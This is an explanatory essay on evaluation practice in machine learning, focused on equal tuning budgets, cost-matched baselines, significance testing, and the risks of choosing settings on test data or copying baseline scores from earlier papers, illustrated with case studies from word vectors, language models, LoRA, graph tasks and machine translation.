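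I(A; M) ≤ I(A; C)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The message cannot reveal more about the answer than the documents do, and a short message will often reveal less. A single agent keeps the documents in view and avoids that loss.

The inequality concerns the information available, so it does not prove that a single agent will perform better. A real model may overlook a fact in a long text that it would have noticed in a good summary. The experiments are therefore the stronger evidence, but they cover only multi-hop reasoning. A multi-agent system might still be worthwhile on tasks where agents can work on separate parts at the same time, because it finishes sooner.

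Counting only thinking tokens also leaves out part of the cost, since agents have to read each other's messages and providers charge for input as well as output. *AgentBalance* (2025) compares multi-agent systems by token cost and latency. It tries every candidate language model in each baseline design and records the score, cost and latency. It then plots the frontier, which shows the best score available at each budget.

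The frontier is a demanding baseline because the older design can use whichever model suits the budget. It also covers budgets between those of two tested systems, since questions can be split between them. If one system costs 1 cent per question and scores 60, and another costs 3 cents and scores 70, sending half the questions to each costs 2 cents on average and should score about 65. A new system that costs 2 cents and scores 64 would beat the cheaper system by four points but would be no improvement on the frontier, because it would score about one point less than the split.

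## The same tuning effort, and scores copied from earlier papers

Developers usually try several learning rates, network sizes or prompts and report the best score, so extra tries raise the result much as extra attempts do at test time. They usually give the baseline fewer tries than the new method. Sometimes they give it none and copy its score from an earlier paper.

### The best of fifty settings

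Suppose two methods are equally good, and that a randomly chosen setting of either is equally likely to score anywhere from 78 to 82. The chance that one trial scores no more than v is (v − 78) / 4. The chance that all of n trials do is that fraction to the power n, and from this it follows that

expected best of n = 78 + 4 × n / (n + 1)

On average, a single trial scores 80, the best of five scores 81.3, and the best of fifty scores 81.9. If researchers try fifty settings for their own method and one for the baseline, they can expect to report a gain of 1.9 points even though the two methods perform equally well.

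Some of the advantage of a long search is real, because a good setting is usually still good on new data, but the rest is luck. Suppose fifty prompts all have a true accuracy of 70 percent, and the developers compare them on 100 questions. Each measured accuracy is typically off by 4.6 points, and the best of the fifty will be near 80 percent if the errors are independent. On new questions, the winning prompt will score about 70 percent. A separate test set therefore removes the gain from luck but not the real advantage of a longer search.

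*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) recommends that papers report the expected best development score for every number of trials up to the number actually run. This takes no extra experiments. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that the proposed estimate is too low on average, because the same trial can be drawn twice. For example, if three trials scored 70, 74 and 80, the original formula estimates the expected best of two trials by averaging the higher score over all nine ordered pairs, including each trial paired with itself, and gets 76.9. The unbiased version uses only the three pairs of different trials, whose best scores are 74, 80 and 80, and gets 78. In a simulation with 25 trials per model, the bias was large enough to put the weaker of two text classifiers ahead. The pass@k formula is the unbiased version for scores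 of 0 and 1.

### Trials, computing time and human time

Equal tuning effort can mean the same number of trials, the same computing time or the same amount of human work, and the choice can change which method wins. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials each of two programs that sort film reviews into five grades. Logistic regression, the simpler method, took 1.56 seconds per trial on an ordinary processor, while a convolutional neural network took 39 seconds on a graphics processor. The network's best development accuracy was 40.5 percent, compared with 39.8 percent for logistic regression. With fewer than about ten trials each, logistic regression had the higher expected score.

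With the same number of trials, the network got 25 times as much running time as logistic regression. If each had 78 seconds, logistic regression could complete its 50 trials and the network only two, and logistic regression would probably do better. Even equal time favors the network, because it ran on a more expensive processor.

Human time is the hardest part of tuning effort to measure. Researchers who know a model well search a narrow range around values that worked before, so each of their trials is more likely to find good values than a newcomer's. Dodge and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure how much past experience went into the usual ranges for a popular model. When they tried to match the published score of BiDAF, a question-answering model, by random search, they estimated that it would take 55 trials and 18 days of processor time. They suspect that BiDAF's developers combined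 intuition with extensive tuning, but the original paper reports neither.

Developers can save computing time by stopping weak trials early, but this can favour the wrong method. Wen and colleagues found that the learning curves of different optimizers may cross several times late in training, as the learning rate falls, so a ranking from unfinished runs may differ from the final one.

Unequal tuning makes a comparison hard to interpret only when the method with the larger tuning budget wins, because the cause may be the method, the budget or both. If the method with the smaller budget wins, tuning it more would not change the result. Readers can seldom tell which method was tuned more. In a random sample of fifty papers from a 2018 conference, Dodge and colleagues found that 74 percent gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10 percent gave the number of trials and 8 percent gave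 the ranges searched.

### Word vectors in 2015

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, chosen so that words with similar meanings have similar lists. Older methods compute the numbers from counts of which words occur near each other. The program word2vec, released in 2013, instead trains a small neural model to tell real neighbours from random words. Baroni and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2014 and found the neural vectors consistently better.

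Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015), in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, noticed that word2vec also contained several useful settings that had little to do with neural training. Its inventors had mentioned some of these only in passing. Levy and colleagues carried them over to the count-based methods, which measure the association between a word w and a neighbour c as

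association = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

A rare neighbour has a very small P(c), so even one chance co-occurrence produces a high association. The corresponding step in word2vec raises every neighbour's count to the power 0.75. If one neighbour occurs 16 times and another once, the rare one's share rises from 1/17 to 1/9, which reduces its inflated association. This one change improved the counting method by an average of more than three points per task.

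They built 672 sets of vectors from the same copy of Wikipedia and tested them on six sets of word pairs that people had rated for similarity and on two sets of analogies ("good is to best as smart is to …"). For the tuned scores in the table, they chose the settings using one half of each test and computed the scores on the other half. Similarity scores are correlations with the human ratings, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the six sets. Analogy scores are the percentage of correct answers.

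| Method | Similarity, plain settings | Similarity, tuned | Google analogies, tuned | Microsoft analogies, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | 55.3 | 61.1 | 67.7 | 53.5 |
| Counts, compressed (SVD) | 61.2 | 63.3 | 59.1 | 46.8 |
| word2vec | 58.5 | 63.0 | 68.9 | 64.4 |
| GloVe, another neural method | 53.2 | 57.3 | 66.6 | 59.1 |

When both are tuned, word2vec and the compressed counts perform almost equally on similarity. On the Microsoft analogies, which test grammar, word2vec still leads the best counting method by 10.9 points. These results support the claim that neural vectors are better on grammatical analogies, but not that they are better in general.

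Baroni and colleagues had run word2vec with its recommended settings, including smoothing, but had run the count-based methods without these refinements. They had also compressed the counts in a standard way that lowered average similarity from 61.2 to 55.1 in Levy and colleagues' tests. They didn't have to tune word2vec for the comparison because its inventors had already tuned the default settings.

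The 2015 search also used different numbers of trials for different methods. It covered 432 versions of the compressed counts but only 24 of GloVe, to which fewer of the settings apply. The smaller search may partly explain why GloVe came last on similarity.

### Older language models, retuned in 2017

In an experiment that Lipton and Steinhardt later cited, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017, *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*) compared the LSTM with two newer designs, the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS. A program had found the NAS design by searching through thousands of candidates. An automatic tuner adjusted the learning rate, the dropout rates and a few other settings for every design, taking about 1,500 trials for a typical model.

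The score was perplexity, for which lower is better. A perplexity of 60 means that the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words. The table gives test scores for models with 24 to 28 million parameters on two collections of text:

| Design | Penn Treebank, earlier papers | Penn Treebank, retuned | Wikitext-2, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
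| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The LSTM ranked last in the earlier papers but first on both collections after retuning. On Penn Treebank, retuning improved the LSTM by 10.7 points and the RHN by only 3.2. Melis and colleagues think the RHN gained less because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly, which is almost unavoidable when people develop a new model.

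They also retrained the best models from different random starting points. This alone changed the scores by 0.4 to 0.5 points, and they advise treating a difference of 1.0 as reliable. The LSTM's lead of 1.4 over NAS on Penn Treebank is slightly above that threshold.

Settings borrowed from another dataset can severely handicap a model. An LSTM with settings tuned for Penn Treebank scored 76.3 on Wikitext-2, compared with 65.9 after tuning on Wikitext-2 itself. That 10.4-point difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the three designs. According to Melis and colleagues, earlier papers had obtained their Wikitext-2 results with borrowed settings.

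### One learning rate for every method

Many papers on fine-tuning large language models still skip this step. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the standard way to fine-tune a model without training all its parameters. It leaves the model's large tables of parameters unchanged and, for each one, trains two thin tables whose product is added to it. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, thin tables with a width (rank) of 128 reduce the numbers to train from 17 million to about 1 million. Researchers have proposed dozens of improved versions, often reporting large gains.

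Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, reviewed 64 papers on improved versions of LoRA. Of these, 46 took their results from a single fixed learning rate, and only one varied the learning rate, batch size and rank together. They then tested nine improved versions against plain LoRA, using learning rates spanning a factor of a thousand. On mathematics problems with a small Qwen model, the best scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 percentage points of each other. Across four kinds of task and models of up to 13 billion parameters, the best scores stayed within one to two percent of each other.

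The peaks came at different learning rates. PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts training from the largest components of the original table, did best at a rate about ten times lower than plain LoRA's. Theory predicts a difference of this kind, because the best learning rate falls as the curvature of the training loss rises, and PiSSA starts from a more sharply curved point. PiSSA will therefore win if a paper trains both methods at PiSSA's best rate, but may lose if both are trained at LoRA's.

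### Four cheap baselines on 24 graph tasks

An audit from October 2026 gave the baselines a fixed tuning budget and compared them with published results. Its subject was networks in which every item has a text, such as scientific papers linked by citations. The task is to assign each item to a category, for example a paper to its field. Many recent systems use large language models for this. Podstawski (2026), in *Big Claims, Small Margins*, took 24 tasks from three studies and ran four cheap baselines on the same divisions into training, development and test items:

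- Word counts: a simple classifier reads the words of each text, weighted by rarity, and ignores the links.
- Neighbours' words: the same classifier also receives the words of linked items.
- Correct & Smooth: a program starts from the first baseline's predictions and adjusts them using the known labels of nearby items.
- Text embeddings: a small neural network reads vectors from an existing text encoder and ignores the links.

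Each baseline had 50 tuning trials, and the program kept the setting with the best accuracy on the development items. Podstawski compared every baseline with the highest average the original study reported for any system based on a language model.

| Baseline | Median shortfall, points | Within 3 points or better, of 24 tasks | Published result significantly higher, of 22 | Baseline significantly higher, of 22 |
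|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 5.5 | 3 | 17 | 1 |
| Neighbours' words | 3.0 | 12 | 16 | 0 |
| Correct & Smooth | 2.3 | 15 | 12 | 1 |
| Text embeddings | 2.8 | 12 | 10 | 1 |

Correct & Smooth, which uses no language model, typically comes within a few points of the best published system, and on one product-data task it scores 3.5 points higher. But the published system scores significantly higher on 12 of the 22 tasks where a significance test is possible, and it leads by nearly 11 points on the two Reddit tasks. The language models therefore help somewhat on many of these tasks, though whether two points justify their cost depends on the user.

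The comparison puts the baselines at a disadvantage in one respect, since the published figure is the best of several systems on the test items, while each baseline is a single system. Podstawski avoided picking the best of the four baselines for each task, which would have given them the same advantage. However, Podstawski had seen interim results before setting the rule that fixed one version of each baseline for the whole table, so the choice of versions may have slightly favoured the baselines.

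### Testing a two-point gap

A gap of two points can be solid or meaningless, depending on how much the scores vary between runs. Welch's t-test needs only the mean m, the standard deviation s and the number of runs n for each system, which a paper can print in a single table cell:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² / n₁ + s₂² / n₂)

The denominator is the standard error, the typical error in the measured gap. Two tasks from the audit have almost the same gap between the published system and Correct & Smooth. The last three columns follow from the rounded figures in the others:

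| Task | Published system | Correct & Smooth | Runs each | Gap | t | 95% range for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell web pages | 77.6 ± 3.1 | 75.7 ± 2.5 | 10 | 1.9 | 1.5 | −0.8 to 4.6 |
| Photo products, few labels | 86.5 ± 0.1 | 84.5 ± 0.3 | 4 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 1.5 to 2.5 |

For Cornell, the standard error is √(3.1²/10 + 2.5²/10) = 1.26, which gives a t of 1.5. This is not significant, because chance alone would give a t above 2.1 or below −2.1 in 5 percent of such comparisons. For Photo, the runs hardly vary, so the gap is almost certainly not due to chance.

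The Cornell result does not establish a tie, because the range includes both zero and a four-point lead for the published system, which would matter to most users. To show that two systems are equally good, researchers should choose in advance a difference too small to matter, such as one point, and show that the whole range lies within that distance of zero. The Cornell range is far too wide for that, and only more runs could narrow it.

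The audit made 88 comparisons, four for each testable task. At the 5 percent level, about four of them would look significant by chance even if no system differed. Podstawski therefore applied Holm's correction, which requires the smallest of the 88 p-values to be below 0.05/88, the next below 0.05/87, and so on until one fails. Two of the three studies had also understated their standard deviations by dividing by n instead of n − 1. With four runs, the corrected figure is 15 percent higher. The third study, which presents a system called KCoT, reported neither the spread nor the number of runs, so nobody can test its two leads.

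The test also accounts only for the kinds of variation present across the runs. On 12 of the tasks, including Cornell, all runs used the same test items, so the Cornell range shows how much the gap varies with randomness in training but not how much it would vary with new test items. On the other 12, including Photo, each run used a newly drawn split of the items, so the Photo range reflects that variation too.

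### Choosing settings on the test set

When a developer picks the setting with the best test score, luck inflates the published result. Podstawski found signs of this in the released code of several projects. The code for LLM4HeG, one of the three audited systems, chooses the learning rate and weight decay with the highest average test accuracy. According to the instructions for a system by Peng, Gu and colleagues, the reported result is the best of several training rounds, judged by test accuracy. Baselines can benefit too. In a benchmark by Wang, Dai and colleagues, the script for the baselines keeps whichever version of a network does best on the test items. It is not always clear whether the published tables came from this code.

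Choosing settings on the test data can have a small effect. Podstawski repeated LLM4HeG's selection procedure with three simpler models on five datasets, and choosing on the test items raised accuracy by 0.30 points on average and 0.91 at most. The full system might behave differently. For word vectors, Levy and colleagues found that settings chosen on the test data scored only about one percent higher on average than settings chosen on separate data. An effect this small would not explain an 11-point lead on Reddit, but it could produce a lead of half a point.

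Using test labels in training is a more serious fault. The code for GNN-as-Judge, a system in which a graph neural network and a language model check each other, retrains the graph neural network on items from the test pool with their true labels. It also scores the language model on 1,000 randomly chosen test items but the graph neural network on all test items.

Luck affects the winning prompt's score more when the test is small and the search is long, which is common when developers tune prompts. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting how well a tuning procedure with a given budget does on new questions, instead of the score of the prompt that happened to win. The method fixes a shortlist of prompts, then repeatedly splits questions that the tuning did not use into one part for weighting the prompts and another for scoring them. In tests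 with eleven models on MMLU-Pro, the winner's score could be too high, and the correction sometimes changed the conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt.

However, the corrected figure describes a mixture of prompts. With the weighting used in the main experiments, a prompt with 80 percent accuracy gets a weight of 55 percent, and one with 60 percent accuracy gets 45 percent. A user who deploys only the better prompt should expect a higher score than the mixture's.

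### When a copied score is usable

Copying a baseline's score saves all the work of tuning and running it. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) read 769 translation papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that copying scores was rare before 2015. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40 percent of papers compared their own scores with copied ones, and 38.5 percent claimed that a method was better although the systems had used different data.

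Small differences in data preparation can affect scores more than a new method does. Marie and colleagues trained the same English-to-German system on data prepared in different ways. When they dropped training sentences longer than 60 tokens instead of 120, BLEU fell from 30.9 to 26.6, yet papers rarely mention this step. Keeping the original capitalization instead of normalizing it raised BLEU from 30.9 to 31.5. Papers also calculate BLEU inconsistently, which adds to the uncertainty.

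Researchers also usually can't run the best significance test on a copied score. To compare two translation systems, they draw perhaps 1,000 new test sets by picking sentences at random from the original one, with repeats, and count how often each system scores higher. This requires both systems' translations, which a copied score doesn't include. Even a large gap between scores doesn't show that the difference is significant. Marie and colleagues replaced one sentence of a Japanese-to-English system's output with a single token repeated 10,000 times. BLEU fell by 6.8 points, but the test correctly found no significant difference, because the whole drop depended on one sentence.

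In 2019 and 2020, 38 papers (17.4 percent) used BLEU as their only metric, copied scores from earlier papers, compared systems that used different data, and used neither a standard scoring program nor a significance test.

The graph audit found similar problems. All 32 baseline scores in one part of KCoT's results table are identical to those in an earlier paper on a system called LLaGA. The KCoT paper says that it adopts LLaGA's settings, but Podstawski found no statement that the scores come from there. Copying scores is risky because papers report different ones for the same systems. KCoT's table lists 94.2 percent for GraphGPT, while a paper on a system called RGLM lists 81.8 on the same division of a set of medical papers, a difference of 12.5 points before rounding. For LLaGA, the two available figures are 95.0 and 90.3. The RGLM code uses its own text features, which may explain part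 of the difference. Whether a new paper reports a double-digit gain over GraphGPT or no gain could therefore depend on which figure it copies.

Whether a copied score is good enough depends on the claim:

| Condition | Needed for a system claim? | Needed for a method claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Same test items and same scoring program | Yes | Yes |
| Same training and development data, prepared in the same way | No | Yes |
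| Same features and comparable tuning | No | Yes |
| Spread and number of runs, or the outputs themselves | Yes, if the gap is small | Yes, if the gap is small |

Authors should also mark copied scores in the table, as Podstawski recommends. If they publish their systems' outputs, later researchers can rescore them and test the difference between them without rerunning the systems. Marie and colleagues did this with translations that teams submitted to the 2020 WMT contest.

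### The case for copying

Marie and colleagues advise against comparing copied scores unless it is unavoidable, but rerunning a baseline also has problems, the most obvious being the compute required. Few laboratories can run 1,500 trials on a competitor's model, and Melis and colleagues warn that tuning as carefully would take far more compute in translation, where the datasets are larger.

A rerun can also score lower than the original because rival researchers know the system less well than its inventors and have less reason to tune it carefully. UniGraph, a 2025 system for networks of texts, reports 48.4 percent for a standard graph network on Cora, a collection of computer science papers. The network's original paper reported 81.5 percent with the same number of labels. The two versions use different text features and may differ in other ways, but a reader would learn more from the copied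 81.5 than from the rerun alone.

New code also brings new errors. Petkar and colleagues reported in 2026 that language models that read only the texts in Cora score about 29 percent, and concluded that the links between papers are sufficient for the task. Podstawski found that their released program takes the texts from one file and the labels from another that lists the papers in a different order. A simple word-count classifier scored 29.1 percent with this mismatch, no better than always choosing the largest category (30.4 percent), and 80.9 percent once the texts and labels were matched correctly. This program may not have produced the published figures, but a result so close to the trivial baseline should have prompted a check.

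It is safest to report both the copied score and the rerun score. If the rerun matches or beats the published score, the authors can hardly have neglected the baseline. When Podstawski checked the audit's code in this way, the standard graph network scored 81.9 percent on Cora, slightly above the published 81.5. Melis and colleagues improved the RHN from 65.4 to 62.2 on Penn Treebank, so their finding that the LSTM beat it there is credible. On a third dataset, which tests character prediction, their largest RHN did slightly worse than the published one, with 1.30 bits per character against 1.27, probably because they trained it for about a tenth as long. The LSTM also scored 1.30, but that tie is weak evidence of how the two designs would compare after full training.
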